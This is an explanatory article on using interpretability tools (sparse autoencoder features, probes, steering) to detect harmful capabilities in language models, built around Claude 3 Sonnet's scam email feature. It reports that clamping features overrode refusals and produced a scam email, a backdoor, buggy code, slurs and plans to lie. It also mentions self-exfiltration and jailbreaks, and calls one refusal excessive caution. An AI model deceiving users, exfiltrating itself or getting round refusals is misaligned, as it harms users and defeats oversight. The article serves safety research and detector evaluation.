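# Using interpretability discoveries to detect and reduce harmful capabilities in deployed language models

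## Activations, features, probes and steering

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a trained neural network and tries to describe them in terms people can understand. A language model such as Claude or Gemini computes an enormous quantity of numbers for every piece of text it processes. These numbers have no obvious meaning, but researchers have learned to find patterns in them that match recognisable concepts. In May 2024, for example, the AI company Anthropic reported a pattern in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to scam emails. Developers hope to use such patterns to limit the harm their models do after release.

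That harm can start with the user or with the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, separates the two cases by who has the bad intent. In misuse, a person deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The paper's example is a model that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, although the model has the information that they are wrong. "Knowingly" here covers a bias left by training as well as outright deception. The categories can overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help copy it out of the developer's computers.

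The distinction between misuse and misalignment affects where to look for evidence. Misuse usually shows in what a person asked for and got, though a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse) may disguise it. A misaligned model can produce text that looks harmless, which is one reason people want to examine the numbers the model computes internally.

### From text to activations

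A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes a result from that token's list and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the token's list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) explains that information from early layers stays available to later ones because layers add to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

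An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers, according to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). A conversation of a thousand tokens therefore produces about four million numbers at a single layer. Activations depend on context, so the word "transfer" produces a different list on a bank's help page than in a fraudulent email.

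An activation can be pictured as a point in space. A list of three numbers marks a point in ordinary space, and a list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is also a list of 4,096 numbers. The dot product, written with a raised dot, measures how far an activation extends along a direction. It is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries.

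### Concepts as directions

Most methods in this field assume that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space, and that an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave it the form that most later work uses. It is motivated by an observation about older word models, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Another argument for it is that layers consist largely of multiplications and additions, so the next layer can extract a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction.

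Individual neurons (the single units of a network) mostly don't correspond to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Elhage and colleagues explain such mixtures by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

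"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated superposition by training a tiny network to store five features in two numbers. When all the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, because any feature that is present also registers faintly as its neighbours. A network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are present at once.

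Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, is false. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, in which some features are directions, has many supporting examples but is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. They recommend making the claim about one feature at a time, for a specified model, layer and dataset.

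An experiment with the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers tried to recover the board position from the activations of a model trained on game records. They were right only 62–75% of the time when they looked for "black" and "white" pieces, but 99% of the time when they looked for "mine" and "yours".

Lee and colleagues also distinguish two claims that the literature often conflates: that a person can recover a concept from an activation, and that the model uses that concept to produce its output. Evidence for the first does not establish the second. To establish that the model uses the concept, one has to change the activation and see whether the output changes accordingly.

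### Finding features without labels

If activations are sums of a few directions from a very large set, it should be possible to recover that set. Bricken and colleagues did this for small models, as did Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Both groups used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

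Write *h* for the activation, rescaled to a standard average size, and *n* for the number of features. For each feature *i* the autoencoder has two lists as long as *h*, an encoder list eᵢ and a decoder list dᵢ, and a single number cᵢ. The encoder computes the strength fᵢ of each feature:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. A feature that matches the activation poorly therefore gets a strength of exactly zero. The decoder then builds a reconstruction, ĥ, from the features that remain:

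ĥ = a + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here *a* is a fixed list, the same for every input, and dᵢ gives the direction of feature *i*. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a great many activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The term before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, and the term after it is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild an activation from thousands of tiny contributions, none of which would need to mean anything. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every decoder list to compensate, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

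Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so as much as a third of it may lie outside the features. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

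The penalty also pushes feature strengths below their proper values, which newer designs try to avoid. A TopK autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) uses a TopK autoencoder that keeps 64 per token in OpenAI's GPT-4o. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and penalizes the number of features that pass their thresholds rather than their strength (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). Matryoshka autoencoders train nested subsets of the features to reconstruct the activation on their own, which discourages a general concept from splitting into many narrow ones. Gemma Scope 2, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, combines JumpReLU with Matryoshka training (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026).

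Researchers name the features only after this procedure, which doesn't refer to scams or any other concept. They look up the texts on which a feature is strongest and write a description, or have a language model write one. The name is a guess that needs testing. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a misspelled variable in a Python program. It was not active on misspellings in English prose, so it wasn't a general detector of typing errors. Nor was it specific to Python, because it responded to similar bugs in two other programming languages. It also responded to division by zero, and they settled on the description "errors in code".

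### Reading a chosen property with a probe

A probe works in the opposite order. Somebody decides which property to look for, collects examples with and without it, and trains a small classifier to tell their activations apart. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the idea for image networks and compared probes to thermometers, since they take a reading without influencing the network. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe has this formula:

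score = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The list *w* contains one weight for each entry of the activation *h*, and *b* is a single number that shifts the result up or down. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training this model, known as logistic regression, adjusts *w* and *b* until scores are near 1 for the positive examples and near 0 for the negative ones.

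Suppose that activations have only three entries and that training a probe on examples of requests for money has produced *w* = (1.5, −0.5, 1) and *b* = −2. A new token has the activation (2, −1, 0.5). The dot product is 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4, adding *b* gives 2, and the score is sigmoid(2), or about 0.88. Another token has the activation (0.5, 1, 0.25). Its dot product is 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.5, adding *b* gives −1.5, and the score is about 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the first token.

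Conversations have many tokens, so a detector needs a rule for combining their scores. In the simplest version described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the probe averages w · h over all the tokens, then applies the sigmoid. The detector in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) computes a score at every token, which makes it possible to intervene while the model is still writing. Both methods add little computation because the model already produces the activations.

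Lee and colleagues report that probing tends to work best around the middle of a network. In one broad comparison on a 28-layer model, the fifteenth layer gave the best results.

A probe is trained to detect a concept its makers chose, and flaws in their examples can make it detect something else. If all the harmful texts in the training set are long, the probe may measure length instead. Features do not require a labelled dataset for each concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that one training run yields millions of features, that finding a relevant one often takes only a few prompts, and that the set may include concepts nobody thought to look for. But the set is not guaranteed to include any particular concept, and they thought it quite likely that their own set was orders of magnitude too small. Tillman and Mossing combine the two tools by training probes on feature strengths instead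 of raw activations.

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction that represents it, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows why. Suppose a model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). A purely "happy" activation then scores 0.6 along the "cat" direction, even though "cat" is absent. A probe with weights (0.8, −0.6) gives that activation a score of 0 and still gives "cat" 0.8. Sparse autoencoders have separate encoder and decoder lists for the same reason.

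### Steering and clamping

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering activations while the model runs. In its basic form, one adds a multiple of a direction *d* to the activation:

h′ = h + s · d

The number *s* sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the activation the other way. For example, adding twice the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the second token's activation from the probe example, (0.5, 1, 0.25), gives (1.7, 1, 1.85) and raises the probe's score from 0.18 to 0.87. The higher score alone does not prove that the model will behave differently. Only the model's subsequent output can show whether its behavior changes, which is why researchers use steering to test whether a model uses a concept.

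Clamping fixes a feature at a chosen value, whatever its strength would otherwise have been. Templeton and colleagues express the value as a multiple of the highest strength they observed for that feature in the autoencoder's training data. They split the activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, set the one feature to its new value in the reconstruction, put the error back unchanged, and let the later layers continue from there. If the feature's current strength is *f*, its observed maximum is *m* and the chosen multiple is *k*, the whole operation amounts to

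h′ = h + (k · m − f) · d

where *d* is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. With *m* = 3, *k* = 2 and *f* = 0.5, clamping adds 5.5 times *d*. At a token where *f* is already 4, it adds only 2 times *d*.

Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token. They usually needed values outside a feature's natural range, and suspected this was because related features normally rise together, while clamping moves only one. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum activation. Near ±100 times the maximum, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Since clamping often puts the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, the resulting behaviour is weak evidence about what the model does without clamping.

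### Measuring a detector

A few ratios measure a detector's quality, whether it uses a probe, a feature or a second model that reads the text. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags. Some papers instead report the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful cases it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so neither is very informative without the other.

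Precision depends on how common the harm is, as well as on the detector. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 90 of them but also flags 9,999 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore below 1%, and a service that blocked every flagged conversation would block about 111 harmless ones for each harmful one. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to about 100 and raise precision to roughly 47%. A test set in which half the examples are harmful would hide this problem, because the original detector's precision on it would be about 99%.

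## The scam email feature: recognising a harm versus committing it

Templeton and colleagues found the scam email feature in the largest of their three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, the one with about 34 million features. They label it 34M/15460472, where "34M" identifies the autoencoder and the second number is the feature's index. In an appendix, they describe it as "Contents of scam/spam emails" and list it under dangerous or criminal behaviour, with features for making drugs, building bombs and planning terrorist attacks. The 2024 evidence about what it does in the model is a few example texts and one steering experiment.

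Templeton and colleagues published five of the twenty texts that activated the feature most strongly in a sample of public web text. Two are worded like typical scam letters, including an instruction to contact a barrister about a transfer of 41 million dollars. In the third, someone says a message "looks spammy a bit", and in the fourth, someone mentions regular emails about how to get millions of dollars. The fifth reads like a parody in a forum thread about cryptocurrency fundraising. So the feature activates on discussions of scams and jokes about them, as well as on scams themselves.

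### The steering experiment

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Write an email asking someone to send money to me." The unmodified model refused, replying that such an email would be unethical, and potentially illegal without a legitimate reason, and that asking for money under false pretences is fraud. When they clamped the feature to 10 times its observed maximum, the model wrote an email headed "Urgent Request for Funds". The email described a "dire situation" due to unforeseen circumstances, asked the recipient to transfer $1,000,000 to the sender's bank account immediately, and promised repayment with interest.

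The prompt in the scam email experiment does not mention fraud, and a student might send the same request before writing to a parent about rent. In announcing the research, Anthropic nevertheless described the experiment as asking Claude to generate a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. The refusal looks more like excessive caution about an ambiguous request, so the published example doesn't show whether clamping the feature would also overcome a refusal to write an openly fraudulent email.

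But clamping did more than remove the refusal. The email mentioned an unexplained emergency and a million dollars, which are both typical of scams and which the prompt didn't ask for. A model that had simply complied might have written an ordinary request for a loan.

Anthropic also says that the feature "presumably" helps the model recognise scam emails and warn users not to respond. The steering experiment does not test this. To test it, researchers could show the model scam emails, ask whether to reply, and compare its warnings with and without the feature suppressed. If suppression made the warnings rarer but left the model's other answers unchanged, the feature would probably be contributing to the warnings. Templeton and colleagues state that their paper "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful.

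### Recognition, capability, disposition and act

Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Similar distinctions apply to scams. A model *recognises* a scam if it can tell scam emails from honest ones. It is *capable* of writing a scam if some prompt or intervention gets it to produce a competent one. It is *disposed* to write scams if it does so under ordinary conditions, for instance whenever a user asks. It *commits the act* when it writes one in actual use.

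A system can recognise scams without being able to write them, as a spam filter does. A chatbot that warns pensioners about fraud can probably write scams too, because the texts that teach a model what scams look like also teach it how they are worded. Safety training mostly aims to make the model less likely to use that ability, and a jailbreak gets around the training for the length of a conversation without teaching the model anything about fraud.

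The example texts for the scam email feature are evidence of recognition, at least in the sense that the activation contains the information. The steered email is evidence of only modest capability, since it is a generic letter with blanks for the names and nobody measured whether it would fool anyone. The model's refusal is evidence of a safe disposition. The experiment involved no act of fraud. Anthropic notes that its users cannot clamp features and that the research added no capabilities to the model.

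Later experiments support a separation between recognising harm and refusing to help with it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the last token of the user's instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the last token of the formatting that follows group by whether the model is about to refuse. When the model refuses a harmless request, the activations at the earlier token sometimes still group with those of other harmless requests. The same may have happened with the request for money, although nobody has checked this in Claude 3 Sonnet.

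The researchers then steer the model along each direction. They append a question to a harmless instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and have the model answer "No" or "Certainly". Steering along the harmfulness direction changes the answer from "No" to "Certainly", so this direction cannot represent only refusal. Steering along the refusal direction generally leaves the answer at "No". The researchers take this to mean that the model's judgement has not changed, but this is weaker evidence, because a push towards refusal would also produce a word like "No". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that certain jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal persists. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

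Recognising a harm can also help produce a refusal. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to synthesise methamphetamine and estimated which features pushed it towards "cannot" as the second word of its reply. The largest contribution came from a general harm feature, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Suppressing this feature because it is active on such texts might make the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Scam-related features could have a similar role, which is one reason not to treat a feature with an alarming name as a harmful part of the model.

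### The other safety-relevant features

Templeton and colleagues report dozens of features that might bear on safety. For some of them they also published steering results:

| Feature | Strongly active on | Clamped to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities | 5 × maximum | Wrote code with a memory bug |
| Backdoors | Discussions of backdoors | Multiple not given | Wrote a backdoor |
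| Sycophantic praise | Lavish compliments | 5 × maximum | Called the user an "unmatched genius" for coining an old proverb |
| Secrecy | Covert activity, discretion | 5 × maximum | Planned to lie to the user |
| Hatred and slurs | Hateful language | 20 × maximum | Alternated racist abuse with condemnation of itself |
| Internal conflict | Dilemmas and quandaries | 2 × maximum | Revealed a word it would otherwise have claimed to forget |

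The unsafe code feature shows the difference between capability and disposition. Unmodified Claude 3 Sonnet completed a short C program correctly, reserving enough memory for a piece of text plus the extra byte that marks its end, and releasing the memory afterwards. With the feature clamped, the model didn't reserve the extra byte, so the program wrote past the end of its reserved memory (a buffer overflow). It also failed to release the memory. These are beginner's mistakes, so the result doesn't measure how well the model could find or exploit a serious vulnerability.

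With the backdoor feature clamped, the model wrote code that opens a network port and sends the user's input to it, added helpful comments, and named a variable "socket_backdoor". Someone planting a real backdoor would hide it, so the example is good evidence that the model could write one, but not that it could conceal one. The feature is also active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive, which suggests a broader concept than its name implies, closer to hidden surveillance or access.

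Templeton and colleagues published no steering result for biological weapons. They label feature 34M/25499719 "Developing biological weapons" in the main text but "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons" in the appendix. The name matters because a service might want to block work on a weapon but not a seminar on arms control. The example texts include descriptions of why such agents are hard to detect and how they might be modified. These examples show that the model represents the subject, as expected of a model trained on a broad sample of human writing, but not whether it could help somebody make a weapon or would do so if asked.

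The hatred result shows the risk of inferring a model's dispositions from its behaviour under steering. Templeton and colleagues stress that the result does not mean the model would say racist things in normal operation, and they compare the clamping to forcing the model to do something it was trained to resist strongly.

### From a feature to a safety gain

Anthropic proposed three uses for discoveries like these. Developers might monitor systems for dangerous behaviour such as deceiving the user, steer them towards better behaviour such as less biased answers, or remove dangerous subject matter entirely. For scams, the argument that a feature makes a model safer has four premises:

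1. The feature is active on scams and on little else.
2. A safeguard can read the feature early enough to prevent harm.
3. The feature affects what the model writes.
4. Acting on the feature works better than the available alternatives.

The three uses don't all depend on the same premises. A monitor can use a feature that doesn't influence the output, as long as the feature reliably accompanies scams. Steering and removal need a feature that does influence the output, but a permanent clamp doesn't need early warning because it applies at every token. Developers have no reason to adopt any of the three unless it has an advantage over the alternatives.

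#### Is the feature active on scams and little else?

Templeton and colleagues measured how well four features with straightforward meanings match their descriptions: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They did not do this for the scam feature. For each of the four, they took about 1,000 activations and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well the text fitted the description. The text fitted well when activations were strong, but less reliably when they were weaker. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

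This measurement covers only texts on which a feature is already active, so it resembles precision and doesn't measure the detection rate. Templeton and colleagues found that rate hard to measure for abstract features, partly because unbiased samples of texts about a concept are difficult to generate. A concept may also be spread over several features. Their appendix lists a separate feature for phishing and spoofing attacks and at least half a dozen for biological weapons, so a monitor that read only one feature in either group could miss many relevant texts.

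A feature could match its description perfectly and still be a poor detector of fraudsters. Suppose that of 1,000 conversations about scam emails, 10 come from people planning fraud and 990 from recipients, investigators and teachers. A feature active in all 1,000 would fit the description "scam emails" every time, but its precision as a detector of fraudsters would be 1%. This problem could arise in practice, since some of the published example texts merely mention scams. Researchers later ran dedicated tests of features as detectors.

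#### Can a safeguard read it in time?

This premise is the easiest to defend, at least in engineering terms. The encoder that Templeton and colleagues used computes each feature's strength separately, so a monitor for one feature can ignore the other 34 million. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the monitor needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, which is negligible next to the billions of operations the model performs. The result is available halfway through the model's layers, before the model has chosen its next token.

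Reading the feature takes little compute, but this is useful only if the feature becomes active before the harm. A request for an email asking for money contains no scam text. If the feature mainly responds to the contents of scams, it might become active only once the model has started to draft one, and a safeguard would have to interrupt the draft. The published texts don't show whether this happens, because they come from public datasets that contain none of the formatted conversations used to train Claude as an assistant.

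One case study gives a little more support. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and by default it claimed to have complied. The internal conflict feature was active immediately before this untruthful reply. Clamping that feature, or a different one for openness and honesty, made the model answer accurately. The feature was therefore active early enough to allow an intervention, but Templeton and colleagues found it by inspecting this particular prompt and did not report how often it precedes honest replies.

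#### Does it affect behaviour?

The steering experiment directly supports this premise. When Templeton and colleagues increased the scam feature's activation, the model's output changed in a way that fits the feature's description. This is much stronger evidence than a list of texts that activate it. Anthropic concludes from such experiments that features causally shape the model's behaviour and are probably a faithful part of how it represents the world.

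But a single example is weak evidence for that conclusion. It covers one prompt and one published reply, so it gives no success rate. It also lacks a control. If clamping an unrelated feature to ten times its maximum also removed the refusal, part of the effect would come from disturbing the model rather than from anything related to scams. The email's scam-like details suggest that the feature had some specific effect, but they don't show how much that effect contributed to removing the refusal.

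The clamp also pushed the feature far above its normal range, so the result is weak evidence about the feature's role in unsteered text. Testing whether the feature matters when the model writes a scam without steering would require lowering it during such a reply and checking whether the scam changes. Templeton and colleagues did test their code error feature in both directions. Raising it made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

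A feature's strength is also a poor guide to its influence. In two analyses of ordinary sentences, Templeton and colleagues set active features to zero one at a time and measured the effect on the model's next word. Strength correlated only weakly with this effect, at about 0.12. In one sentence, about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten most influential. They call this example somewhat cherry-picked, so the exact figures may not carry over to other texts.

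In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied the difference more systematically in two Gemma 2 models. They gave 100 random features from every layer an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens associated with its direction. The output score measures how much raising the feature makes the model favour those associated tokens. Few features scored high on both. For example, a feature with a high input score for the word "primary" had no useful steering effect, and raising it strongly made the model repeat "school". Raising a "hair" feature with an input score of zero made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

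Features in the early layers mostly had high input scores, features in the late layers mostly had high output scores, and features in the middle layers scored low on both. The scam feature comes from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, but it evidently can steer the model. Both scores depend on particular tokens, so they may underrate an abstract feature that affects the whole plan of an email. The finding is mainly a reason not to assume that another feature can steer the model just because it has a promising name.

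The amount of steering needed also varies between features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that the layout of the feature directions partly predicts this amount. In one of the models tested, Qwen3-8B, the layout also helps predict whether a feature can be steered at all. The setting of 10 in the scam experiment is therefore specific to that feature, and a developer would have to find the right setting for any other.

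#### Does acting on it beat the alternatives?

The 2024 paper offers the least evidence on this premise, and its one relevant comparison concerns steering. For seven concepts, Templeton and colleagues built an alternative direction from the same one or two positive examples they had used to find the feature, subtracting the average activation on negative examples from that on the positive ones. The alternative worked about as well as the feature for gender bias and agreement, but only the feature gave useful results for the other five concepts, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors.

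That is an advantage when examples are scarce, but scam emails are plentiful, and Templeton and colleagues say other methods may do as well or better with more examples. They did not include the scam feature in this comparison or compare it with a text monitor. Ordinary safety training, the alternative already in place, had led the unmodified model to refuse.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who had published ten predictions about the paper two weeks earlier, made this criticism in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) on the day the paper appeared. Casper credited the paper with a proof of concept for finding safety-relevant features, but not with finding and removing a harmful behaviour *competitively*. Casper also objected that the examples were cherry-picked and lacked baselines. In the comments, Casper suggested that a fairer test would be to choose a set of changes to the model in advance,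 then see whether the autoencoder can make them as well as existing methods do. Choosing in advance matters because researchers who search millions of features for good demonstrations will find some.

Other commenters replied that it was important to learn whether the method works on large models at all. This is a good defence of the paper as research, but the case for using the scam feature in a product still needs the comparison.

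### A "test set for safety"

Besides the three uses, Anthropic hoped that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety". In machine learning, a test set is examples that developers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned something general. Safety training can remove every bad behaviour that developers see in their trials but leave others that appear only after release. Developers might find these by examining the model's features.

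Templeton and colleagues point out that this works only if the features keep their meaning in situations unlike the data used to find them. They found two encouraging signs. Many features were also active on matching images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Features also tended to respond to both abstract discussion and concrete examples of a subject. The unsafe code feature, for example, responds to both essays about vulnerabilities and vulnerable programs. If that holds generally, an autoencoder trained on discussions of a danger may also have features that respond to the danger itself. This breadth is a drawback for detecting misuse, because a monitor has to distinguish a scam from a conversation about one.

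A test set also has to cover the problems that matter. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later estimated in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, far more than the roughly 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet. He still hopes for a "brain scan" that would reveal most of a model's problems, including tendencies to deceive and vulnerability to jailbreaks. But with so many concepts missing, a scan that finds no active feature for a danger is weak evidence that the danger is absent.

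## Discovered features compared with purpose-trained detectors

A company that wants to catch scammers can train a probe on the model's raw activations, using examples of scam requests and harmless requests, instead of relying on a scam feature discovered with an autoencoder. Researchers have compared the two approaches on well over a hundred tasks since 2024. The purpose-trained probe usually does at least as well, and single features did much worse in the most direct test on harmful requests. Exceptions include a filter for personal data that the technology company Rakuten runs in a product.

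### What the tests compare

In these tests, researchers use labelled examples to choose the features that matter for a task. They usually compute each feature's average strength on the harmful and the harmless training examples, keep the *k* features whose averages differ most, and train a logistic regression on them. With *k* = 1, the result is the kind of detector one could build from the scam email feature. A feature probe is any probe that takes feature strengths as input, and a raw probe is one that takes the activation itself.

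The autoencoder computes its features from the activation, so a feature probe has no information that a raw probe lacks. Features might still help when training examples are limited, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful concepts has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the data. It might therefore classify new kinds of input more accurately.

Most of the tests report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can make a detector look better than it would be in use. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested raw probes on attacks from datasets not used to train them. On Llama 3.1 8B the average AUC was about 0.90, but at a false positive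 rate of 1% the probes detected only 31% of the attacks.

### Detecting harmful requests

Anthropic's first study of the question, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024), gave features a slight edge in some conditions. The researchers trained probes on features and on raw activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, using synthetic prompts and models that included Claude 3 Sonnet. Feature probes did about as well as raw probes, or perhaps slightly better, on other synthetic prompts, but slightly worse on a set labelled "human". Their biggest advantage was on prompts in other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or in encodings such as base64, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw probes. Bricken and colleagues called raw activations a strong baseline and asked readers to treat the findings like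 preliminary results at a lab meeting.

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, published by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind in March 2025, reported the opposite result. The detectors had to recognise harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. The team added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and made others harmless without changing their wording, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. A final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and ways of making prompts harmless that were not in the training data.

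The raw probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. No single feature could fit the training set. Probes on about 20 features could fit it, and they also did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the raw probe on the unfamiliar data. The team had predicted the opposite. It suspected that it had trained its autoencoder on too few real chats. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Partly because of these results, the team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

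A score of 0.999 may also mean that the test was easy. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that probes reach near-perfect scores on many public safety datasets after very few labels, because the words alone reveal the answer. Wu and Wei built harder datasets from pairs of prompts that differ only in the deciding words. For example, one prompt asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless version asks the same about stage money. On pairs of true and false statements, a probe trained on a million labels still had an AUC of only about 0.94 on a model with 72 billion parameters. Wu and Wei did not test feature probes, so how well features would do on such pairs is unknown.

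Raw probes also depend on what their training examples cover. DeepMind's training set contained four jailbreaks, which probably helped with the two new ones. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), probes trained only on plain prompts caught most plain harmful requests but missed many inside a jailbreak template, and making the probes larger did not reliably help.

### More tasks and stronger baselines

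Features might suit other tasks better than they suit detecting harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and focused on conditions where they expected features to help: few examples, a rare category, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

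In their main test, Kantamneni and colleagues examined whether adding feature probes helps someone who already has five standard classifiers for raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with feature probes among the candidates and once without. This procedure prevents researchers from trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever one did best on the test data.

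With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Feature probes brought no meaningful gain when examples were few or one category was rare. Validation scores are a poor guide when labels are wrong or data is unfamiliar, so for those cases Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single feature probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations. The feature probe did not outperform logistic regression in either case.

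These probes used only the last token of each text. Bricken and colleagues had instead used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, a method called max-pooling. This suits features because each one is zero at most tokens, so its maximum shows whether the concept came up. The individual entries of a raw activation have no such meaning, and max-pooling them works poorly. With max-pooling, feature probes beat last-token probes on raw activations on 19.6% of tasks, compared with 2.2% without it.

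Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the raw probes a suitable method for using the whole text, attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token. With these probes included in the comparison, the features' win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a companion post, describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results for features disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

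Weak baselines may explain some other positive results. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found an advantage for features on safety-relevant datasets, but its probes on raw activations read only a single token. A critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), warns against attributing the whole disagreement between studies to pooling, because the studies also used different features and classifiers.

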